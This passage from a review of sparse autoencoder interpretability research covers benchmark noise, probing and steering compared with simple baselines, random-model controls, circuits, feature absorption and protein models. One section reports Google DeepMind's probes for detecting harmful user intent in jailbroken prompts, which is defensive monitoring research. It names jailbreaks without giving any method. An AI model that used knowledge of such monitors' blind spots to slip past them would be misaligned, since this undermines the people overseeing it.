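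The audit also weakens some of SAEBench's evidence for Matryoshka, since TPP and SCR are two of the five evaluations on which Matryoshka did best. But its advantage is probably real, because it also did best on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, and the tests with known features favor it too.

### How noise produces winners

Chanin describes progress in SAE design as a series of small comparisons in which each new paper builds on the variant that won the last one. If the scores are noisy, honest researchers can repeat this process many times without making better SAEs.

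Suppose a student tries ten variants of a design, all exactly as good as the baseline, and evaluates each once. The chance that at least one scores above the baseline is 10 in 11. On sparse probing with one latent, where s is 0.009, the best of the ten will score on average about 0.014 above the true value. That is well below the 0.035 needed for a reliable difference, but researchers had no published threshold until May 2026. Choosing the best of ten also raises the chance that a variant will pass the threshold by luck.

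The student then writes a paper about the variant that scored best, with a plausible explanation of why it works. Reviewers looking for an original contribution see a new method with a better score and may never hear of the other nine. The same thing happens when ten groups try one variant each and those with null results don't publish. Having eight evaluations to choose from gives each variant more chances to come out ahead on at least one.

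Evaluating the same SAE again removes only part of the noise. In the comparison of Matryoshka variants, the random starting point accounted for 71% of the variation in one-latent sparse probing scores, and the choice of variant for 5%. Researchers therefore have to train a design several times, from different random starting points, to find out whether it is better on that metric.

The audit shows that this could happen, but not how often it did, because it didn't retest the claims of published papers. The gains of the best-known designs of 2024 are unlikely to have been luck. The papers introducing them mostly claimed better reconstruction, and in the audit the main reconstruction measures ranked the four Matryoshka variants identically from all three starting points. The doubt about those designs is whether reconstruction was worth improving. Small claimed gains in interpretability or in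 the separation of concepts are more likely to be noise.

The audit's thresholds might help a reader judge the results for Temporal SAEs. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced their new loss term with a simpler one, the accuracy of five-latent probes on Pythia-160M fell by 7 percentage points for identifying a question's topic and by 10 for identifying the question itself. Both drops are several times the threshold for five-latent probing, which is 1.2 points. On the same model, Temporal SAEs scored 0.81 on automated interpretability and BatchTopK scored 0.85. The team treated these scores as nearly equal, but the difference of 0.04 is above the audit's threshold of 0.016 and could be a real loss of interpretability. These comparisons are rough because the thresholds come from other datasets and another SAE and leave out the variation between training runs.

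### What more seeds would cost

Averaging over several runs makes smaller differences detectable. With S runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula for the smallest reliable difference is

t × s × √(2/S)

where t is a statistical factor that shrinks as the number of runs grows. It comes to about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five, compared with 3.9s for one. (The paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from its own formula.) For one-latent sparse probing, five evaluations of each SAE would lower the threshold from 0.035 to about 0.013. If each run also includes fresh training, s has to include the variation from training and will be larger.

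Training one of the Matryoshka variants on 300 million tokens took about three hours on an H100. Comparing two designs with five training runs each would take about 30 hours, plus 4 to 9 hours to run sae-probes and RAVEL on the results. The Brown University team timed an H100 at about two and a half times the speed of an A100, so the whole comparison would take about a day on the four A100s that a typical academic might have. Covering six levels of sparsity, as SAEBench does, would take about six days.

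Repeating training runs is inconvenient before a deadline, but a GPU shortage doesn't explain why a group with the hardware to repeat them would train each design only once. A habit of reporting single runs, or a wish to spend the time on another variant, seems more likely. A shortage explains even less on artificial data, where an SAE trains in 15 to 20 minutes on one H100.

Longer training runs are harder to repeat. Each SAE that Chanin trained on 1.5 billion tokens took 12 hours, and the audit used only one starting point for each because more would have taken too much compute. Checking the benchmark also took far more compute than using it. The reported experiments used roughly 700 to 850 H100-hours, mostly to evaluate checkpoints, and Chanin estimates that the whole project used two to three times as much. That total would occupy four A100s for five to ten weeks.

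## Controlled tests of sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

From January 2025, researchers at universities, a non-profit and Google DeepMind compared SAEs with methods that don't use them, a comparison missing from benchmarks that only rank SAEs against one another. SAEs usually lost when the researcher already knew which concept to detect or produce. Some of the losses shrank when other researchers chose the latents differently, and some of the tests were more informative about the scores than about the SAEs.

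### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues at MIT tested whether SAEs improve probes when good training data are hard to get. They expected SAEs to help because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents is less likely to learn accidental patterns. They ran most of their experiments on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

For each text, the team recorded the activation at the last token in layer 20. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. Five baselines, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used the activation itself. The team scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

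With 113 datasets and several methods, SAE probes would sometimes score highest by luck. The team therefore simulated how a practitioner would choose a method. They picked the ordinary method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. The change in test AUC measures how much having SAE probes available improves performance.

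With plenty of balanced data, this process picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The team then cut the training data to as few as two examples, or made one class as rare as 5%, and still found no average gain. Validation data would have been misleading when training labels were wrong or test texts differed from the training texts, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases. The SAE probe did worse on average in both cases.

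One latent shows how an SAE probe can fail on new texts. It recognised the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts, where it did not fire on the French phrase.

SAEs were more helpful for finding problems in the datasets. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences that a standard grammar dataset had labelled as correct. Another showed that, in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. Ordinary logistic regression could also reveal both problems, but Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that the search was considerably easier with SAEs and Neuronpedia. They suggested that SAEs might outperform the baselines in a test that limited the researcher's time.

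In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text, a step called pooling, instead of its strength on the last token. To explain this earlier result, Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents the same way on 60 datasets. SAE probes then outperformed ordinary ones 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% without pooling.

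But their ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the team added a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Anthropic had also pooled its baseline across tokens, taking the highest value of each entry in the activation vector. This works poorly because a single entry rarely represents anything by itself. Most of the SAEs' apparent advantage therefore came from giving the ordinary probe less useful information from the text.

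A commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than ordinary probes in these tests. The team ran every task on the layer where the ordinary methods did best on average. If the model had no clear direction for a concept at that layer, an ordinary probe could combine many weakly related directions, while an SAE probe could use only 16 or 128 latents. Someone replied that this favoured ordinary probes somewhat but doubted that it mattered much. The objection adds little to the case for using SAEs to build classifiers for known concepts, but it does mean that poor results from an SAE probe are weak evidence that the latents fail to match the model's features.

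### Google DeepMind's test of harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar test on a safety problem. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts from users who wanted something harmful, even when a jailbreak disguised the request. The training set had 4,046 prompts. They used another 3,850 prompts, from other sources and with different jailbreaks, to test whether the probes worked on unfamiliar prompts.

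The team made the task harder by including harmless prompts that contained harmful text. In one version, the user asked only how many words the text had. A probe that reacted only to dangerous words would wrongly flag these prompts as harmful.

Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on both sets. A probe on a single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

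The team tested whether the SAEs' training data explained the gap. Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on the chat model's own conversations, so the team fine-tuned them on such conversations. This closed only about half the gap.

One preparation step slightly favoured the linear probes. SAE latents had helped the researchers notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before the test. Otherwise, the linear probes might have relied on the formatting and failed on new prompts.

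This experiment counts against the idea that conference rewards produced the refutations. The researchers posted the results as an informal update because they thought the material was a poor fit for a paper. They had also put much effort into SAEs themselves, and the result was one reason the team gave SAEs lower priority.

The two probing studies are not independent, however. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, and Smith and colleagues cite the MIT results as part of the reason they changed their minds. The shared authors may have applied the same idea of a fair test in both studies, so the agreement is less persuasive than agreement between separate teams would be.

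### Steering and concept detection in AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), almost all at Stanford, tested detection and steering on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept they assembled 144 training examples. Half contained the concept, and GPT-4o mini wrote those for less than $0.00006 each.

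To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it work the concept into its answers. A language model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer graded 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0, for example when a fluent answer ignores the concept.

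The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
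| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It takes almost no computation and beat SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs, which suggests that a direction that detects a concept may be a poor way to make a model produce it.

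Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of a Neuronpedia description raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so in many cases the dictionary did contain a useful latent. But a classifier that only counted words did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.914.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions put SAEs at a disadvantage. If a latent's description is wrong, GPT-4o mini writes examples of the concept described. The supervised methods learn that concept from the examples, while the SAE still uses a latent for something else.

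AxBench shares no authors with the two probing studies, although the researchers thank Nanda for suggestions on choosing latents. Alongside its negative result, it introduced a new benchmark and ReFT-r1, which reviewers could have valued for their originality. It is therefore hard to tell how much a conference would have rewarded the negative result alone.

### Replies about the choice of latents

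Several researchers replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), from the Technion and Northeastern University, distinguished latents that respond to a pattern in the input from latents that change the output. A latent that activates on "primary" looked easy to interpret, but turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school". Steering with a latent that promotes "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

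To find latents of the second kind, they project the latent's direction onto the model's vocabulary and note the 20 tokens it should promote most. They then turn the latent up while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

P = (1 − r/V) × p

The latent's output score is P with the latent turned up minus its normal value. Since V is large, the score for a successful latent is close to the token's probability. The "hair" latent scored 0.81, so a hair-related token had become by far the most likely to come next.

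The table compares their results on Gemma 2 9B with those in AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the reply, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in the reply, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means in AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

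Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the filter accounts for only part of it. At layer 31 their SAEs scored 0.387 before filtering, compared with 0.140 in AxBench, and filtering raised that score by about a fifth. Other differences in how the two teams steered must explain the rest. The filter also drops concepts whose latents steer badly, while the AxBench scores for the other methods cover all the concepts. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't drop it just because the SAE has no good latent for it.

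The title of the most direct reply, *Steering LLMs?* by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), says that SAEs "can" outperform simple baselines. The two researchers, at the Technical University of Denmark, replaced the Neuronpedia descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They ran Gemma 2 9B on the posts and matched latents to the tags. For each site, they kept the 50 best matches that passed their other checks.

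On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench and far better than SAEs had, though prompting still did better. This comparison has the same weakness as the previous one, because the method starts with latents that match a tag well, whereas AxBench's LoRA scores come from a fixed list of other concepts. Prompting scores also rose with the new labels, which suggests that some of the improvement came from the concepts being simpler.

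The two replies give different explanations for the result. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered by output score, but removing the filter had only a modest effect. Better labels had a larger effect in their experiment.

By August 2026, researchers were studying how to choose latents as a topic in its own right. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual practice of taking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour does not find the best ones for steering. Latents that point in a similar direction to a probe tend to steer about equally well, so the paper proposes including them.

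These repairs make SAEs more competitive, but two of them rely on labels or a trained probe. A researcher who has those can also compute a difference in means or fine-tune the model. Only the output score keeps the original advantage of SAEs, which is that researchers don't have to collect examples of the concept.

### Random models and random dictionaries

Some groups instead checked whether SAEs would still score well when there was little or nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Bristol, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. They then calculated automated interpretability scores for 100 latents from each SAE.

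On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the team gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between tokens and activations. Scores then fell almost to chance.

In random models, latents mostly fired on one token or a handful of tokens, in both early and late layers. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they captured more abstract ideas. The automated score did not reflect this difference because a description such as "fires on the word *the*" is easy to verify.

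The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which readers could take to mean that SAEs find meaning where there is none. Heap and colleagues later changed the title to a narrower claim about the metrics, which fits the evidence better. They now say that an SAE might correctly describe the simple structure that a random network passes on from its input.

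Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably worse than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer model. A group that could study only tiny models might have concluded that the metric worked.

In a related test, Paulo and Belrose, of EleutherAI, trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. For one SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents also appeared in a second run. Two runs should agree much more closely if SAEs recover a fixed list of the model's features. The latents may still be useful, since there could be more than one sensible way to divide the model's activations into features.

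For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, several of whom are at HSE University in Moscow, trained three kinds of restricted SAE on Gemma 2 2B. The first kept its random decoder directions throughout training, and the second kept its random encoder. In the third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

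The table gives the scores that the paper puts forward as its main comparison.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These restricted SAEs could still learn. In the third kind, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this leaves room to learn a great deal. In the other two kinds, half of the SAE still trains normally. The scores show that the remaining learning barely improves results on the usual tests, which is a problem for the tests even if fully trained SAEs are better in some other way.

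The same team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, while TopK recovered 43%. *SynthSAEBench* had ranked Matryoshka first, but the features in that benchmark formed hierarchies, which suit Matryoshka's design. Rankings on artificial data evidently depend on the kind of features researchers put in.

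### Why the results differ

Many of the studies reached different conclusions because they tested SAEs for different purposes. Lamsiyah and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg compared results within and across the 138 studies in their survey. They concluded that how useful an SAE is depends on the goal, the baseline, the information each method receives and the rest of the procedure.

Whether a latent helps or hurts depends on the goal. One group improved multilingual search by removing latents that track which language a text is in, so that a query could match documents in other languages. In CLaS-Bench, researchers strengthened the same kind of information to make a model answer in a chosen language.

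CLaS-Bench also shows how hard it is to find the cause of a gap. Ordinary activations scored 84.5 and SAE latents 42.3, while asking in English for the target language scored about 68. The researchers added the reconstruction error back after each edit, so information lost in reconstruction doesn't explain the SAE's low score.

Missing layers probably don't explain the whole gap either, because the five layers with SAEs included layer 20, where the ordinary method did best. The strength of the edit may also have contributed. Lamsiyah and colleagues found that the reported SAE score used a strength of 5, while the text of the original paper gives 15 as the best setting. The ordinary method was better as the researchers applied it, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

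The choice of prompt can affect results as much as the choice of method. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, researchers strengthened a group of latents involved in judging whether a film review was positive. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 45.3 to 82.5 under one prompt but only from 86.4 to 89.4 under another. Two groups that each tried a different one of these prompts could have published opposite conclusions about whether the method was worth using.

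Some studies gave the SAE information that a user would not have. In a test of question answering with distracting documents, researchers adjusted the latents towards the known correct answer. Their success shows that adjusting latents can correct an error, but not that a system could find the error by itself.

The choice of test questions can have a similar effect. An early study of unlearning used only the biology questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the answer options. For one model, this filter left 172 of 1,273 questions. It was a sensible way to find facts the model could reliably recall, but the results can't be compared directly with scores on the full set.

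The disagreement over classification is only partly resolved. A study that reported gains from SAEs compared them with probes on the last token, and the MIT results suggest that a stronger baseline would have reduced those gains. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating this as the full explanation, because the two studies also chose latents and trained classifiers differently. Settling the disagreement would require an experiment that keeps the model, data and labels the same and changes one part of the procedure at a time.

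### What the tests needed

A typical university group had more than enough resources to run most of these tests. The estimates in the table assume that an A100 runs at 40% of its top speed.

| Test | SAEs | Labelled data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Released | 113 datasets | About 7 A100-hours to collect activations at one layer (estimate) |
| Wu and colleagues | Released | 144 examples per concept | 70,000 short answers per steering method and layer |
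| Smith and colleagues | Released, then fine-tuned | 4,046 training prompts | Not reported |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Released | Stack Exchange tags | Up to a day on one H100 machine for most sites |
| Heap and colleagues | Newly trained | None | 5 to 6 A100-days for the largest model (estimate) |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Newly trained | Existing benchmarks | 12 A100-hours per SAE |

The estimate for the MIT study assumes that every text reached the 1,024-token limit, so the true figure is probably lower. Most of the effort went into collecting datasets and building good baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their code on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

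The last two studies needed more compute because no released suite included SAEs for random models or SAEs with random parts. For Korznikov and colleagues, training three designs and three restricted versions of each at five sparsity levels would mean 60 SAEs. At 12 hours each, this would take about a week on four A100s. They ran most of this comparison from a single random starting point.

Released SAEs influenced which models Wu and colleagues tested. They say they preferred models with existing SAEs to reduce training costs. They stopped at Gemma 2 9B because nobody had published descriptions of the latents for the 27-billion-parameter model. Citing limited resources, they also ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts and only on the smaller model, which made this part of the study smaller but did not change its question.

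Using a released suite also made a negative result more convincing, because critics could have dismissed a group's own SAE as badly trained. That objection was harder to make against Gemma Scope, which Wu and colleagues considered the best set of SAEs available for Gemma models.

### Why the tests came late

AxBench appeared 15 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, but AxBench and the MIT study both came within about six months of Gemma Scope. The timing suggests that researchers were waiting for good SAEs on capable models, and that the suite helped them test the method as well as use it.

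But researchers could run useful tests without Gemma Scope. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger, who found that SAE latents were worse than neurons at separating geographic facts in GPT-2 Small. That model has about 124 million parameters and runs on almost any GPU, so limited compute can't explain why such comparisons remained rare.

Conferences accepted the refutations too. ICML published Kantamneni and colleagues' paper in 2025, and ICLR published Paulo and Belrose's in 2026. Researchers may have expected reviewers to be less receptive, or found it easier to publish a new design with a better reconstruction score. The timing is consistent with both explanations, but also with the possibility that few people thought the comparison was urgent.

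Kantamneni and Engels give a more specific reason why negative results were slow to appear. In *Takeaways* they describe several cases where SAEs did better at first but lost their advantage once the two had built a stronger baseline. A team that stopped before building that baseline would have had a positive result to publish. They also write that they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes it less likely that they set out to produce a striking refutation.

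Google DeepMind had more compute than universities and less need for conference papers, but it was no quicker to test SAEs against simple baselines. In a progress update, its interpretability team listed its main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team later wrote that much of the field had hoped SAEs would uncover a model's true concepts. People who believed this had less reason to ask whether an unfinished tool could already beat a linear probe.

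## What university groups discovered with small models and released autoencoders

Most of the tests against simple baselines measured how well SAEs do a task the researcher had already defined. University researchers also used SAEs to learn how language models work, study proteins, and find patterns in large collections of text. Much of this work needed only a small model or SAEs that someone else had trained.

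### Tracing a circuit and removing a bias

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for a particular behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits made of parts that people could understand. The team, led from Northeastern University, trained 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M, one on the embeddings and three in each of the six layers.

They gave the model pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured its preference for the plural verb:

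m = log P(are) − log P(is)

To find out how much a latent matters, a researcher can run the model on the first text, set the latent to the strength it has on the second, and see how m changes. Doing this separately for every latent would take too long, so the team estimated the change from the gradient:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a₂ − a₁)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the latent's strengths on the two texts. If a latent rises from 0 to 2 and m rises by 0.3 for each unit of strength, the estimated effect is 0.6. The team averaged the gradient over ten points between a₁ and a₂, which is more accurate but slower, and noted that this was feasible because the model was small. They kept the latents with the largest effects and estimated the links between them similarly.

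To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with its average value and calculated

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where C is the circuit, M the whole model, and ∅ the model with every part averaged out. A circuit that fully explains the behaviour scores 1. Fewer than 100 parts explained most of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The comparison somewhat favoured SAEs, because the circuits could include reconstruction errors, and each error is a whole vector instead of a single number. Circuits without the residual stream's errors worked much less well.

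The same method helped correct a biased classifier. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 latents, read examples of what each one responded to, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including one that fired on words about women in women's biographies. They switched off those 55 and kept the rest, such as a latent for "RN" and "nurse".

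The table gives accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
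| 55 latents off, chosen by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, even though the team used no labelled examples that separated gender from profession. But the team tested only one task on one very small model, and they had chosen the bias themselves. Someone who already suspected gender bias could use other texts labelled by gender to find a gender direction in the activations and remove it. The team did not include this baseline.

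SAEBench later turned the experiment into its SCR evaluation, which Chanin audited and found unreliable for ranking SAEs. The audit does not undermine the original result, because Marks and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy directly.

They also used a program to group similar predictions and find a circuit for each group, which produced thousands of circuits. One group seemed to contain a single behaviour, predicting the word "to", but its circuit showed two mechanisms, one for phrases like "excited to" and another for phrases like "asked us to".

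Marks and colleagues called SAE training the main bottleneck in applying their method to larger models, and expected other people to release the SAEs they would need. Training their own 19 SAEs on 2 billion tokens each would take about 18 hours on one A100 at 40% of its top speed. The compute needed to train SAEs therefore limited the size of the model they studied, but they still asked an ambitious question about it.

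### Why a latent for "starts with S" misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked whether a latent that seems to detect a simple property really does. They chose a word's first letter as the property because anyone can check it. The project came out of LASR Labs, a research training programme, and only Chanin also had a university affiliation.

The team gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the Gemma Scope latent that best matched each probe. In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where latent 1085, which detects forms of that word, fired instead.

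Latent 1085, the latent for "short", had absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 does. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had much effect.

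Chanin and colleagues proved that the usual training loss encourages this. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Most words beginning with S have the activation f₁, and "short" has f₁ + f₂. The amount of absorption is δ, between 0 and 1:

- Latent 1 has the encoder f₁ − δf₂ and the decoder f₁.
- Latent 2 has the encoder f₂ and the decoder f₂ + δf₁.

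On "short", latent 1 has strength 1 − δ and latent 2 has strength 1, so the SAE returns

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The strengths add up to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty is lowest when δ is 1 and latent 1 is inactive. On other words beginning with S, latent 1 has strength 1 for every δ, so absorption doesn't increase the penalty. Many SAEs keep their decoder directions at length 1. In those SAEs, the total strength falls from 2 to √2 instead of to 1, so absorption still lowers the penalty.

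Designs without an L1 penalty have the same problem. In TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, absorption frees a place for another latent to activate. The team found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on artificial data and in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. A researcher who relied on a latent to detect deception could miss cases without warning, because the latent would look correct on the examples that activate it most.

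Released SAEs made this study much broader than the team's own computing power would have allowed. The team trained each of its own SAEs on one A100, and said compute constraints had kept it from testing more SAEs of other designs. The proof and the artificial examples, which explain why absorption happens, needed almost no computing power.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington continued this theoretical work in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They define a concept as a set of examples and ask when latents can pick out exactly that set. In an SAE with a ReLU, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the examples that activate several chosen latents at once lie in a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If examples of something else lie in the middle of a concept's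 examples, no such combination of latents can separate them, however large the dictionary. The team illustrated the theory with two-dimensional artificial data, ten classes of images and Yelp reviews. Their theorems describe what an SAE could represent, but training may not find it.

### The same circuits in ordinary neurons

Marks and colleagues had seemed to show that circuits need far fewer latents than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that most of this advantage came from what the earlier work had counted as a neuron. The two lead researchers were at both Stanford and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory.

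An MLP computes a list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes them with a matrix to produce its output. Marks and colleagues had counted any entry of a vector as a neuron, including entries of the mixed output. Arora and colleagues used the numbers before mixing. Because the nonlinear function acts on each of these separately, training is more likely to give each one its own role.

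They repeated the subject-verb agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, using Llama Scope SAEs for comparison. Circuits made of unmixed neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries from the MLP's output, and SAE circuits were somewhat smaller still. The team then switched to RelP to estimate each part's effect. RelP holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed for a given input, so it needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and SAE circuits were no longer smaller than neuron circuits. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported these results.

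The team also reproduced a circuit that Anthropic had found with transcoders in one of its own models. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The program found 257 important neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as the parts of Anthropic's circuit, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

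This method doesn't require training SAEs, but it still needs descriptions of the neurons, which another Transluce project had already produced for this model. A circuit of 257 neurons is also too large for a person to interpret easily, and the team knew Anthropic's groups before sorting their own neurons.

The result weakens the argument that compute limits explain earlier research. Changing which numbers count as neurons made the larger difference, and it required no SAE or extra GPUs. A group could have tried it on Pythia-70M in 2024. Arora and colleagues point out that Anthropic's circuit research also lacked this comparison, so the omission wasn't limited to groups with little hardware.

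### Protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in the chain. University biologists have an advantage in interpreting these models because decades of laboratory work have produced databases of what the parts of a protein do. Researchers can compare latents with these databases instead of relying on a language model's descriptions of them.

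In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) of Stanford trained SAEs on every layer of ESM-2-8M, a protein model with only 8 million parameters. They compared the latents with 433 biological concepts from the Swiss-Prot database, such as binding sites. In the best layer, 2,548 latents clearly matched a concept, while no layer had more than 46 neurons that did. The latents covered up to 143 concepts, compared with up to 15 for the neurons.

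Part of this difference arises because a layer has more than 10,000 latents but only 320 neurons. About 14% of the neurons matched a concept in the best case, compared with about 25% of the latents. The neurons were also entries of the model's embeddings, and Arora and colleagues' results suggest that such entries are a weak baseline.

The scoring rule made a good score easier to reach for both. One latent fired on only two positions in a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fired outside such a region, but it covered only 1.1% of the positions. Simon and Zou instead counted the share of regions where it fired, which raised this figure to 100%. That makes sense for a latent that marks a precise site.

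Simon and Zou's control with random weights gives stronger evidence. When they shuffled the model's weights, none of the latents matched a biological concept, although hundreds still detected individual amino acids. Unlike the automated scores in the Bristol tests, matching latents to the database therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one. The trained model's latents also pointed to annotations that seemed to be missing from the database, which is useful to biologists whether or not the latents explain the model.

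### Hypotheses from text

Movva, Peng and three colleagues at Cornell and Berkeley used SAEs to suggest explanations for patterns in text. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes their method in three steps. If a researcher wants to know which headlines attract clicks, an SAE first turns each headline's embedding, a vector that summarises the whole text, into a short list of active latents. A statistical model then selects the latents that best predict clicks. Finally, a language model compares headlines that activate a selected latent with headlines that don't, and describes the difference as a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks.

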